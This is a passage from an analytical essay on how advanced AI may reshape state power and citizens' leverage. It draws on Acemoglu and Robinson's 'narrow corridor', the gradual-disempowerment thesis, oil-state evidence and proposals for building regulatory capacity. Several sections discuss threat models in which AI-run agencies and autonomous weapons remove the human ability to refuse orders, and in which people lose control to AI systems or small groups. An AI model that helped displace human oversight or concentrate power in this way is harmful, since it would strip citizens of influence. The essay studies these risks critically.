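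Their account of where the habit came from appears to be wrong. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes the rolling stop as a feature the company designed and released in October 2020. It worked only if someone had enabled it in the settings, and only below 5.6 miles per hour, at all-way stops on roads with limits of 30 or less, with good visibility and no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby. Tesla knew of no related crashes. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, the company decided to disable the feature with a software update, in a recall covering 53,822 cars. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying there had been "no safety issues".

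The example still illustrates the loss of discretion, perhaps better than before. Officials can be lenient informally, but that may be impossible once someone has to program the leniency. An officer who ignores a rolling stop judges one driver on one occasion, and nobody has to defend the decision as policy. Tesla had to write its exception as a rule for thousands of cars, so a regulator who accepted it would have approved breaches of traffic law in advance.

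It is weaker evidence about cheap monitoring, because no camera caught anyone and no driver paid a fine. The remedy in this case changed the cars rather than the law, whereas Bullock and colleagues also hope that automation will expose badly written laws and prompt legislators to reform them.

### New ways for private groups to organise

AI could also strengthen society by making cooperation easier. Bullock and colleagues imagine organisations that coordinate people through hundreds or thousands of AI agents and outcompete traditional hierarchies. Agents could also negotiate agreements that are too difficult to arrange today. A factory and the 5,000 households affected by its smoke cannot easily agree on compensation, so a government usually sets one limit for everyone. If each household had an agent bargaining for it, the households and the factory might reach a better arrangement with less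 regulation.

The same tools could coordinate people who do not know what they are part of, and Bullock and colleagues mention AI-assisted coups. They therefore think governments may have to limit access to the most powerful coordination tools, much as they control dangerous biotechnology. The state would then decide who may organise and how well, a power that a society in the corridor needs to keep for itself.

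### Inside the government

Bullock and colleagues also trace the effects of AGI at three levels of government, beginning with individual decisions. They expect AI agents to take over most desk work under the supervision of human officials. This could make some decisions fairer. The US tax agency audits many people who claim a tax credit for low earners, partly because simple software can check their returns, and these audits fall hard on Black single mothers. A more capable system could take account of people's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich. But outsiders may be unable to tell why it made a decision, nobody can punish it, and if many agencies use the same model, they may all repeat its mistakes.

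AI agents could fill the separate offices of a bureaucracy like the one Weber described, or a single system could replace them all. Either might be faster and more predictable than human staff. Bullock and colleagues think centralised control may be the most important danger, because a few people could direct everything an agency does without relying on thousands of officials who might object.

The remaining level is democratic feedback. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can predict people's political preferences. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", simulations that would represent citizens who lack the time or knowledge to take part. They think it is reasonable to use a twin as a proxy if it represents a person's interests accurately in 99% of cases. But they worry that someone could manipulate the twins, that the twins might leave out something important,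 and that people would lose dignity by delegating their part in democracy.

Even an accurate twin might weaken society in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense. Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty* explains that their Leviathan stays shackled partly because people are inclined to protest when governments abuse their power. A twin can report that its owner is angry, but a government has less to fear from recorded opinions than from people who are used to organising.

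### What they recommend

To keep countries in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards and institutional changes. Privacy-enhancing technologies could let an agency check one fact about a person without seeing the rest of the file, except in defined circumstances. Research into how AI systems reach their decisions would help people hold those systems to account. Bullock and colleagues also recommend that human officials keep oversight of automated agencies and that regulators update the law, including antitrust law, for private users of AGI.

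They also want large-scale public deliberation, protected against misuse. One model is Community Notes on the social network X, where users attach corrections to posts. Its published algorithm favours notes that people on different political sides find helpful. Finally, they urge governments to plan for several possible futures and to try out new institutions locally before needing them.

These proposals fit the Red Queen logic, since some strengthen the state and others the public. But most require a government to fund or accept restraints on itself, which the governments most likely to become despotic have the least reason to do. The proposals can also conflict. For instance, strong privacy protection would make it harder to find a hidden laboratory. The exceptions for defined circumstances are meant to deal with this, but they protect people only if the government stays within them.

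### Does the corridor predict anything?

Bullock and colleagues argue that AI could either strengthen or weaken the state, so almost any outcome would fit their argument. Acemoglu and Robinson's model is more exact and yields three testable predictions. State capacity should reach its highest level where state and society began with roughly equal power. Countries should find it harder to become free the longer they have been despotic, so Acemoglu and Robinson do not expect modernisation to lead China smoothly to democracy. And if the same shock strengthens two states with equally organised societies, the state that was stronger beforehand should be more likely to turn despotic. Applied to AI, this would make new surveillance tools most dangerous where the state is already stronger than society.

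To test any of this, researchers must know how strong state and society were before the outcome. Wang points out that social science has no reliable measure of society's capacity. Acemoglu and Robinson say only that it is "plausible to believe" Prussia started in or near the zone that leads to a shackled state. Their evidence that free states grow stronger is also thin. They estimate that Swiss taxes were about 10% of national income in 1860, against 5% in Prussia. But the Swiss central government took only about 1.8%, and they found no figures for the cantons. They inferred the cantons' share from the ratio of local to federal taxes in 1965 and 2018. The federal government did not tax incomes until the 1930s, so modern ratios are a poor guide to 1860.

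Another objection, from Surdea Hernea (2022) in *Book review*, is that Acemoglu and Robinson had to patch their theory by adding another type of state, the "Paper Leviathan", which has the outward forms of a state but little real power. If researchers can add a type whenever a country fits badly, the theory describes history more than it predicts it.

In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (July 2026), Songhori tried to supply the missing numbers. He had four language models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, trace the history of twelve countries up to 2020, mostly decade by decade, at a total cost of about $15. For each period, a model first listed the events and trends that had changed the power of state or society. It was then given its earlier scores for that country and scored the power of each from 0 to 10, using a fixed description of each level.

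By Songhori's reading, eleven countries ended up where he expected. Chile, for instance, left the corridor with the 1973 coup and moved back towards it after 1990. The exception was Zambia, which he had classed as a Paper Leviathan but the models placed inside the corridor. The models agreed moderately about changes from one period to the next. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.68 for the state and either 0.66 or 0.70 for society (the paper gives both figures), below the 0.8 that researchers usually consider strong.

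Songhori also compared one model's scores with V-Dem, a large database of expert ratings. Levels of society's power often matched well, with a correlation of 0.89 for China, but changes in state power hardly matched in France or Britain. He attributes this to his choice of V-Dem measure, control over territory, which barely changes in settled countries. That explanation is fair, but it leaves the state-power scores without much independent support.

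A larger problem is that the models' scores may repeat material from their training data, which Songhori acknowledges almost certainly included V-Dem's ratings. His scoring prompt also names *The Narrow Corridor*, and one model's notes on Britain in the 1830s mention Acemoglu and Robinson's interpretation of the period. The reference model gave India's state 8.5 out of 10, whereas Wang reads the book as describing an Indian state with little real capacity. This suggests that the scores are not simply copied from the book, but the mismatch is hardly reassuring, and the four models also agreed less about changes in India's state power than about any other country's.

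Songhori drew the corridor's edges only as an illustration, so no score can prove that a country has left it. Anyone can rerun his study with different prompts, which makes the theory easier to debate, but the study does not yet test the theory's predictions.

Other critics doubt that two axes can capture what matters. Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, praises the book's historical sweep but wants "state" and "society" broken down into their parts and counterexamples addressed. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, in a review that the Mercatus Center summarises, calls the theory mechanical and says it neglects the influence of ideas. She also says it treats necessary conditions as sufficient; if she is right, a country could balance its state and society perfectly and still not be free.

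Wang thinks the theory gives too much weight to how countries started, and calls its picture of unbroken state domination in China "too stylized". He also objects to treating state and society as separate competitors, because powerful private people have often done the state's work for it. This second objection matters for AI. A frontier AI company can resist a government, which seems to put it on society's side of the graph. But if the government runs its agencies on the company's systems, the company's strength becomes part of the state's. Society's score could then rise because a few companies had grown powerful, even though ordinary people had no more control over the state than before.

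## The case that states may stop depending on their citizens

The grand bargain has lasted partly because each side needed the other. Suleyman fears that governments will become unable to keep their promises, but they could also lose their reason to do so. If AI supplied the labour, revenue and force that a government now gets from its people, it could neglect them without losing much. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in the same way as organisations adopt better AI, even if no machine seizes power.

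### What governments get from their people

Citizens influence the state openly by voting, but Kulveit and colleagues think they also influence it because it cannot function without them. It needs workers to tax, officials to run its programmes, and soldiers and police to enforce its laws. In Tilly's account, European subjects won rights from rulers who needed their money and service. A similar dependence gives modern governments a selfish reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

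Suppose a training course costs the government $10,000 per person and raises each trainee's lifetime earnings by $40,000. If the government taxes those earnings at 30%, it gets $12,000 back, so it has a financial reason to fund the course even if no official cares about the trainees. If AI takes over most of the work they trained for and the earnings gain falls to $5,000, the government recovers only $1,500. The course will then survive only if politicians value it for the trainees' sake or voters insist on it.

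David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gave a historical version of the argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He thinks democracy spread because countries that educated their people and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies. If so, competition between countries could favour governments that rely on AI once AI is better than people at fighting and producing goods. Competition cannot be the whole explanation, since many people had to struggle for the vote, but tactics such as strikes put pressure on a government only if it needs the strikers' work.

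The change can happen without anyone planning it. An agency automates its case work because the queues are long, and an army buys autonomous weapons because its rival has them. As wages shrink, the treasury taxes AI companies instead. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may come to see human decision-making as "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized".

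*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions lose some of their capacity for judgement each time a decision bypasses people. Eventually people still have the vote and formal authority, but no longer know enough to contest the AI systems' decisions. Such a state would be a despotic Leviathan, which might have more capacity than any state today and, with cheap monitoring, little need for quasi-voluntary compliance.

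### The power to refuse an order

A ruler who wants to break up a protest by force needs a minister to pass on the order, commanders to relay it and soldiers to fire. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the crowd. In Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. This check is usually invisible, because rulers avoid giving orders they expect people to disobey.

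The possibility of refusal is a weaker check on an order when fewer people are needed to carry it out. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others, and one refusal stops the order. The chance that everyone obeys is about 8% in a chain of 50 people (0.95 to the 50th power) and about 77% in a chain of five.

Real soldiers do not decide independently, since each is more likely to refuse an order if others already have. Numbers also matter because a ruler can often replace one soldier who refuses, and may be able to dismiss a few officers, but not most of an army.

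Officials limit rulers in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a bureaucracy staffed by people can do only what people can think of and are willing to carry out. Using software to select people for arrest could weaken that limit, because an official may have relatives among those people and software does not.

This check does not always work. Armies have fired on crowds many times, and rulers can choose units with no ties to the protesters. Disobedience can also threaten democracy, as when officers stage a coup or civil servants stall a policy that voters chose. Automation could protect an elected government from both, if the government controls the machines and leaves office when it loses an election.

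Designers could try to build refusal into the machines, such as by making them reject illegal orders. Someone would still have to define an illegal order and prevent the ruler from changing the definition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave any room for human disobedience. It suggests that rival states might agree to keep people in charge, because they have more to fear from fully autonomous weapons than from each other's commanders. But an arms race rewards speed, and requiring a person to approve each action would slow the weapons down.

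### What happens when a state lives on oil

No government has yet replaced its people with machines, so the main evidence comes from countries whose governments depend on oil revenue. Political scientists call them "rentier states" because much of their income is rent, paid by foreigners for a resource that few citizens help to produce. A government with this income can tax lightly, which gives people less reason to demand a say. It can also buy support and pay for more police.

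In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He measured reliance on oil by fuel exports as a share of the economy, and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. He estimated how reliance on oil affected a country's score five years later, allowing for the country's income, religion, earlier score and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

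A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 lost about 1.5 points. Food and crop exports had no such effect, which fits the theory, since farming employs many people and most of the money goes to private sellers. Oil lowered scores much more in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, new oil exports worth $10 billion a year lowered the predicted score by 0.93 points if income per person was $800, but by 0.16 if it was $8,000.

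The evidence on taxation, which matters most for the argument about AI, is weaker. When Ross added taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%, so light taxation may explain part of that effect. But the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. Ross also quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts but little pressure for democracy.

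### The dispute over the oil findings

Oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed changes within each country, using data that go back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to reduce democracy. Ross had already reported in a footnote that his oil result lost statistical significance when he used a similar method.

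In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis with the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Only four countries produced significant amounts of oil in 1949, and foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers.

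They also object that Haber and Menaldo's histories of individual oil countries lack a control group. Those countries became slightly more democratic over time, but countries without oil democratized much more.

Andersen and Ross estimate a modest effect, and its size depends on when they assume it began. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if they assume a 1980 start, and by 4.7 points if they assume 1984. They think these figures are too low because the averages include democracies, which oil may not harm. They concede that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change.

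Later reanalyses disagree about whether the post-1980 effect is real. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, attribute it to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa that researchers mistook for a global pattern. But Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a meta-analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil reduces democracy. The best-supported finding is the narrower one that oil helps existing autocracies survive.

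The evidence is more reassuring for established democracies, which have the most to lose from AI. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* compared 12 countries that made giant oil discoveries with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that were already highly democratic were unaffected.

Guyana is a harder test because its democracy was fragile when ExxonMobil found oil there in 2015. Its president refused to leave office for five months after losing the 2020 election. Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, blame the crisis on winner-take-all politics in an ethnically divided country and on parties that were only weakly committed to democracy. The crisis began in 2018, before oil production started, so oil revenue cannot have caused it. The expectation of oil might have raised the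 stakes, though.

### Would AI revenue work like oil revenue?

Norway is less reassuring than it looks because it had a strong democracy before it had much oil, and its government still needed Norwegians to teach, nurse, pay taxes and serve in the army. AI could remove several of these dependencies at once, which oil has not done anywhere. The danger may therefore be greater than the oil studies suggest, but for the same reason those studies are little help in estimating its size.

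It also matters who receives the money. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil hurt democracy only once governments captured the profits. AI profits go first to companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. Governments may find AI income harder to capture than oil income, because a company can move a data centre to another country but not an oil field. Where companies keep most of the income, a government might depend on a few firms instead of its citizens, and the firms would gain the bargaining power that taxpayers lost.

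*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax AI use soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their people. But this tax would also make governments less dependent on taxing workers. Citizens would benefit to the extent that they could make the government share the proceeds, and the tax alone does not give them that power.

The paper also claims that most people in the oil states of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Rentier governments can be generous, and Ross cites work arguing that Saudi spending programmes helped reduce pressure for democracy. AI revenue may be more likely to produce a comfortable population with little influence than a destitute one.

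### Whether votes and property would be enough

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents, answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the income. Pensioners offer some support for this. Few of them earn wages and no army would conscript them, yet many democracies treat them well, largely because they vote. But those states still need most other people, and the workers who pay for pensions expect to receive them later.

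A vote can remove a defeated president only if someone can make him leave. Guyana's defeated president conceded after months of pressure at home and abroad. If machines had staffed his army and ministries, he might have had much less to lose by resisting the pressure at home.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that if AI does all the work, the income will still go to people, because people own the capital. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would own enough to live on, so everyone else would depend on redistribution.

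Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but once wages have disappeared, someone who loses their dividends or public payments has no other income to fall back on. Courts protect the dividends and legislatures set the payments, so both incomes depend on the institutions whose incentives have changed.

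Davidson's main disagreement is about who would lose power. He doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose it, since AI that reliably followed their wishes could warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite such AI is ten times less likely than a few people holding nearly all of it, or than a catastrophe caused by AI that does not share human goals. Defenders of the original argument answer that formal authority can outlive real power. They give the example of the British monarch, who cannot spend the taxes that officials still collect in the crown's name. The example is imperfect, because Parliament won much of the crown's power by overthrowing Charles I and James II.

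This disagreement matters less for the grand bargain than Davidson's concession that a state loses an incentive to serve citizens who have no economic value, and that power could then pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials. The bargain would be broken for everyone else even if that group stayed firmly in charge.

He also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond, perhaps with help from better AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a response to common objections, Kulveit points out that leaving the problem to future AI is awkward, because people would be trying to stay in control by doing exactly what the AI told them.

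Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI, perhaps well before the most powerful systems arrive, and thinks their conflicts could redirect or reverse the trend. This is a good reason not to treat the outcome as inevitable. But strikes and refusals work best while governments still need workers and soldiers, so a movement that formed after automation was largely complete would have much less bargaining power.

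## The case that governments can build the capacity in time

If citizens have the most influence before automation is far advanced, a lot depends on how quickly governments can improve. Some reformers are hopeful because they blame governments' weakness largely on rules and habits that governments are free to change. Pahlka and Greenway (2024), in *The How We Need Now*, call rebuilding US state capacity "a political choice". They think earlier administrations did not set out to make public services hard to use, but never made fixing them a priority.

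American history partly supports the view that governments can build the capacity in time. In 1883, reformers won a merit-based system for federal jobs to replace political patronage. From the 1890s to the 1920s, the Progressive movement, which drew on both parties, made public administration more professional. So a badly run state can improve a great deal, but this improvement took about forty years, and regulators for advanced AI would have to be ready sooner.

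### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, offer one. They want democratic governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building, at almost any expense, the ability to regulate well later. (Charlie Bullock is not the Bullock who co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*.) In the announcement by their own organisation, the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock rest the argument on four assumptions:

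1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
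4. The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

In an earlier draft, Winter and Bullock made a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Without it, pessimists can accept the argument too, since they also want well-informed regulators. But the four remaining assumptions support only half of the strategy, because someone could accept all four and still want strict limits on AI while the government builds its capacity. To argue against such limits, Winter and Bullock rely on a similar assumption to the one they dropped, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

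They also reject leaving AI to the market, though they have some sympathy for the idea because they think governments have often regulated new technologies badly. In their view, excessive rules on nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing polluted air. Yet hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to national security, governments will intervene whatever libertarians prefer, and an unprepared government is more likely to impose harsh or clumsy rules. Even a company that dislikes regulation therefore has some reason to want competent regulators.

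Strict precaution would forbid developers to build a system until they had proved it safe. Winter and Bullock think this would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Defenders of strict precaution argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that authoritarian states would continue the research anyway. Their answer shows that the extinction argument cannot settle the matter alone, but not that AI is as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one. Under their own second assumption, nobody knows which is more likely.

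They are just as doubtful that governments can predict which rules they will need. In 1992, for instance, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately.

### What governments would do now

Most of Winter and Bullock's measures would help governments find out what AI companies are doing. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months about matters such as safety tests and security. California and New York already require the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock want federal reporting and publication rules, followed by outside audits to check whether companies keep to their plans.

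Employees may know about dangers that no report mentions. California protects workers who report a breach of the law, but its special protection for reports of catastrophic AI risk covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer in another department who reported a danger might be protected only if they could show that it was illegal. Winter and Bullock want federal protection for anyone at these companies who reports a serious danger to the right agency, even if it breaks no law.

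Regulators also need rules they can update quickly. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and a few months later the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so it may understate the model's full cost, but the bill's threshold would still have become outdated. Changing it would have required another bill, whereas an agency with the power to define which models were covered could have acted sooner. Legislators can also pass "if-then" rules, which take effect only under specified conditions, such as when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability.

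The remaining measures are more practical. Governments would test models themselves and pay for independent testers, and the United States would give CAISI, its testing centre, a basis in law. They would also help companies protect model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. If a foreign government steals the weights, no domestic rule can control how it uses the model. Winter and Bullock therefore propose detailed security standards that would be voluntary except for companies seeking federal grants or contracts.

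They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of helping would be worth the money because the stakes are high. This gives a government little help in deciding what to do first, since almost any sensible measure would pass the test. It also treats money as the main limit. A government needs specialists to read the reports and test the models, and Winter and Bullock say hiring them is the most important part of building capacity. They blame slow procedures as well as low pay for the difficulty in hiring, so a larger budget would not be enough.

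### How a law goes wrong after it passes

In 2017 a security researcher named Jack Cable beat 600 others in a contest to find flaws in the Pentagon's software. The team that ran the contest encouraged him to apply for a job. His application listed the programming tools he had used, but the human resources officer who screened it saw no connection with the job description and rejected him. When the team asked human resources staff to speak to him, they advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years. He got the job only after several increasingly senior officials intervened.

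Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, traces such absurdities to sensible laws. Congress wanted the government to hire on merit. Cautious officials decided that the safest way to avoid accusations of bias was to let only human resources staff judge applicants, and many now wrongly believe that the law requires this. Pahlka calls this process, in which each layer of government turns a general principle into a stricter instruction for the layer below, the "cascade of rigidity". She describes the same process in computer security, where the law lets agencies choose from about 300 protective measures but officials routinely insist on all of them.

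Procedures also accumulate. The Defense Department's main rules for buying equipment were once seven pages long and now exceed 2,000. Pahlka and Greenway describe a cycle in which critics doubt an agency, officials add procedures to prove they acted properly, and the extra work makes the agency perform worse, which gives critics more to doubt. Each new rule may be reasonable. In 2017 San Francisco stopped doing business with states whose laws on gay rights and abortion it opposed. City staff had to apply for 538 waivers in a single year, and the ban had not changed any state's policy when the city repealed it after seven years.

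Pahlka (2024) testified to the US Senate that leaders had mistaken the digital revolution for a change of tools and so treated it as a purchasing problem. They wrote elaborate rules for buying technology when they needed to hire people who understood it. An AI regulator could repeat this mistake by buying tests from a contractor when nobody on its staff can judge their quality.

Separating policy from delivery harms new laws most. MACRA, a US health law, was meant to pay doctors more for giving better care to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Congress exempted doctors who treated very few Medicare patients, because the paperwork could overwhelm small practices. Pahlka and Greenway report that the agency in charge first interpreted the exemption to mean that every doctor had to collect and submit a full year of data to prove they qualified, so exempt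 doctors would still have had to do the paperwork. Many doctors were already threatening to leave Medicare, and rural patients would have suffered most if they had.

Another clause let small practices form "virtual groups". Agency staff took this as an order to build a social network, a "Facebook for Doctors". A technologist on loan from the White House doubted this and broke protocol by asking the House of Representatives' legal drafting office, which confirmed that Congress only wanted to let small practices report together. Staff corrected both mistakes in time. But her question would probably never have reached the drafters through the usual channel, so the law's success depended on someone willing to bypass it.

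*How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes how Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion British reform of 2014, failed. The Ministry of Justice gave the supervision of low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies and paid them partly according to whether those offenders committed new crimes. It ran no pilot, and probation staff objected. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive and cannot show which company deserves the credit, so the ministry was paying for a result it could not properly measure. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did reoffend committed 22% more offences each. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

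This failure complicates one of Pahlka and Greenway's recommendations. They admire the British system because ministers sit in Parliament and can quickly adjust the details of a law through secondary legislation, which American agencies cannot do. Britain had that advantage in 2014, but it did not help because the ministry went ahead without finding out whether the payments could work.

Cases like these explain how laws go wrong, but they cannot show how often, because reformers choose them to make that point. They also do not show how much of the trouble comes from procedure and how much from politics or lack of money. The lesson is still useful for AI, where a law that exempts small developers could easily end up making them file the same reports as everyone else to prove that they are small.

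### Could AI rebuild the state?

Some reformers expect AI itself to give governments the capacity they lack. In *The Agentic State*, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) describe how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could change ten areas of government, from benefits to procurement. Agents would handle routine cases and pass unusual ones to people. They would check live business data instead of periodic reports, bringing enforcement closer to perfect. They would continuously adjust detailed rules as results came in, producing what Ilves and colleagues call "living laws". If that worked, it would close the gap between policy and delivery that Pahlka complains about.

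Ilves and colleagues concede that technology alone will not fix government and that many current AI projects will fail. They do not cover the regulation of AI, so their case bears on it only indirectly. An agency that pays benefits faster may win some trust and free some staff, but this will not give it the expertise to test a frontier model. They also suggest that governments pay suppliers of AI agents for each outcome delivered, which carries the same risk as the probation contracts wherever outcomes are slow to appear or hard to attribute.

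The Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, makes a similar case in its September 2026 report on building an "AI-enabled state". According to The National, the institute wants AI at the centre of government to spot threats, preserve the lessons of earlier decisions and simulate policies before ministers commit to them. Politicians would still decide which risks to accept. A simulation might have exposed the two-year delay in the reoffending figures, but probation staff already opposed the reform, and a government that overrides its own experts could also ignore a simulation.

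Besides promising better decisions, the Tony Blair Institute argues in *Public Service Reform in the Age of AI* that a state rebuilt around technology would restore legitimacy. Levi's evidence that good services do not reliably produce trust is a reason for caution. In polling reported by The National, four out of five Britons lacked confidence in governments' ability to regulate AI effectively, and faster services would not obviously change their minds.

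The Tony Blair Institute's estimates also need care. UKAuthority's *Tony Blair Institute bangs drum for AI in local government* reports its claim that AI could save councils in England and Wales time worth up to £8 billion a year. The institute compared the work of one council's staff with a database of 19,000 tasks, rated by how much AI might affect them. It concluded that AI could automate or improve at least 26% of the tasks, saving a million hours a year worth £30 million. This estimate values each hour at £30 and assumes that staff would use the time well, but nobody measured an actual saving. The institute may also have a commercial interest. Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva report in *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* that it has been developing AI tools to sell to governments, and that Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, has given or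 pledged it £257 million.

Sceptics reply that a new tool does little for an agency that keeps working in the old way. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, recalls that factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s but gained little from them until the 1920s. At first owners used one motor to turn the same central shaft that a steam engine had turned. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Government's equivalent of the central shaft is the way it funds projects, buys technology and assigns responsibility. Re:State's *The Scaling State* (2026) looks to these arrangements to explain why British digital strategies have produced so little. Unlike a private firm, a tax office has no competitor that could take its customers if it fails to reorganise.

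The available figures from 2025 and 2026 cover how widely officials use AI much more than what it achieves. Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*, count 3,611 uses that US federal agencies had reported by April 2026, 445 of them high-impact. Hill's organisation, Re:State, asked 1,265 British civil servants in 2025 whether they used AI at work. Of the 30% who did, 59% at least sometimes used tools that their department had not provided, which suggests that staff want AI sooner than their employers can supply it. Neither figure measures whether anyone received a faster or more accurate decision. An agency could test this by giving a tool to randomly chosen offices and comparing their delays, errors and appeals with those of the other offices. Even a tool that works may change little if the agency is slow to act on its findings, as in the tax trial that Bullock, Hammond and Krier describe.

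### Delay, reversal and misuse

Pahlka cites an official finding that US agencies take four years on average to make a rule through normal public consultation. If a government first needs three years to recruit specialists and learn from companies' reports before it can draft a good rule, the whole process would take seven years. That is soon enough if transformative AI arrives in ten years and the government starts within the next three. If AI arrives in five years, the rule would be two years late even if the government started today.

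If-then rules could shorten the wait, because officials can consult on them before anyone needs them. A new specialist body may also grow faster than an old bureaucracy can reform. Bullock (2026) points to the early successes of the UK's AI Security Institute, which has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart. Pahlka and Greenway warn, however, that isolated good practices often disappear when an emergency ends or the people responsible leave.

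A later government can also undo the work deliberately. Officials abandoned the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. A statute would have been harder to remove, but Congress passes few; only 27 bills became law in 2023. Winter and Bullock want agencies to define which models the rules cover, so that the definition can keep up with the technology. But an agency under a hostile president could use the same power to raise the threshold until the rules covered no models.

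Winter and Bullock do not ask for wider emergency powers, because governments could misuse them. They say that in its dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of War appears to have abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need the same powers in a real emergency, for example to keep a dangerous system out of military supply chains. They prefer measures that would be hard to turn against citizens, such as testing and whistleblower protection, and they suggest forbidding officials to use AI systems that carry out illegal orders.

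For the powers that remain, Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to oversee agencies. This could restrain an overzealous regulator, but it would be much less useful against an abuse that the White House supported. Only Congress or the courts could then stop the abuse, and Winter and Bullock themselves say the federal government has so far been "totally incapable" of passing substantial AI legislation.

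## The case for relying on more than the national government

If Congress cannot pass a substantial AI law, other organisations may have to do some of the governing. Some people propose relying on the AI companies and on private firms that could inspect them. Others propose relying on international bodies, or making society robust enough to depend less on prevention. All of these could reduce the work that national governments have to do. But someone would still have to compel the unwilling, raise money for protection that nobody buys voluntarily, keep dangerous information secret and settle disputes, and at present the state does most of this.

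### Companies that already make rules

In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, a summary of his 2021 essay for Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that a few very large technology firms can now take control of societies, economies and even national security from states. He calls this order "technopolar" and thinks it could end the system of sovereign states that diplomats usually date to 1648.

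Large companies have always had political influence, but Bremmer treats technology firms differently. According to the Star Tribune's *Big Tech is a growing geopolitical force*, he argues that other multinationals work in physical places, where governments regulate them well or badly, while technology firms built the digital space they work in and so decide what can happen there. He calls this "a form of sovereignty" in a passage quoted in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, though he adds that the firms "face constraints on their power to act".

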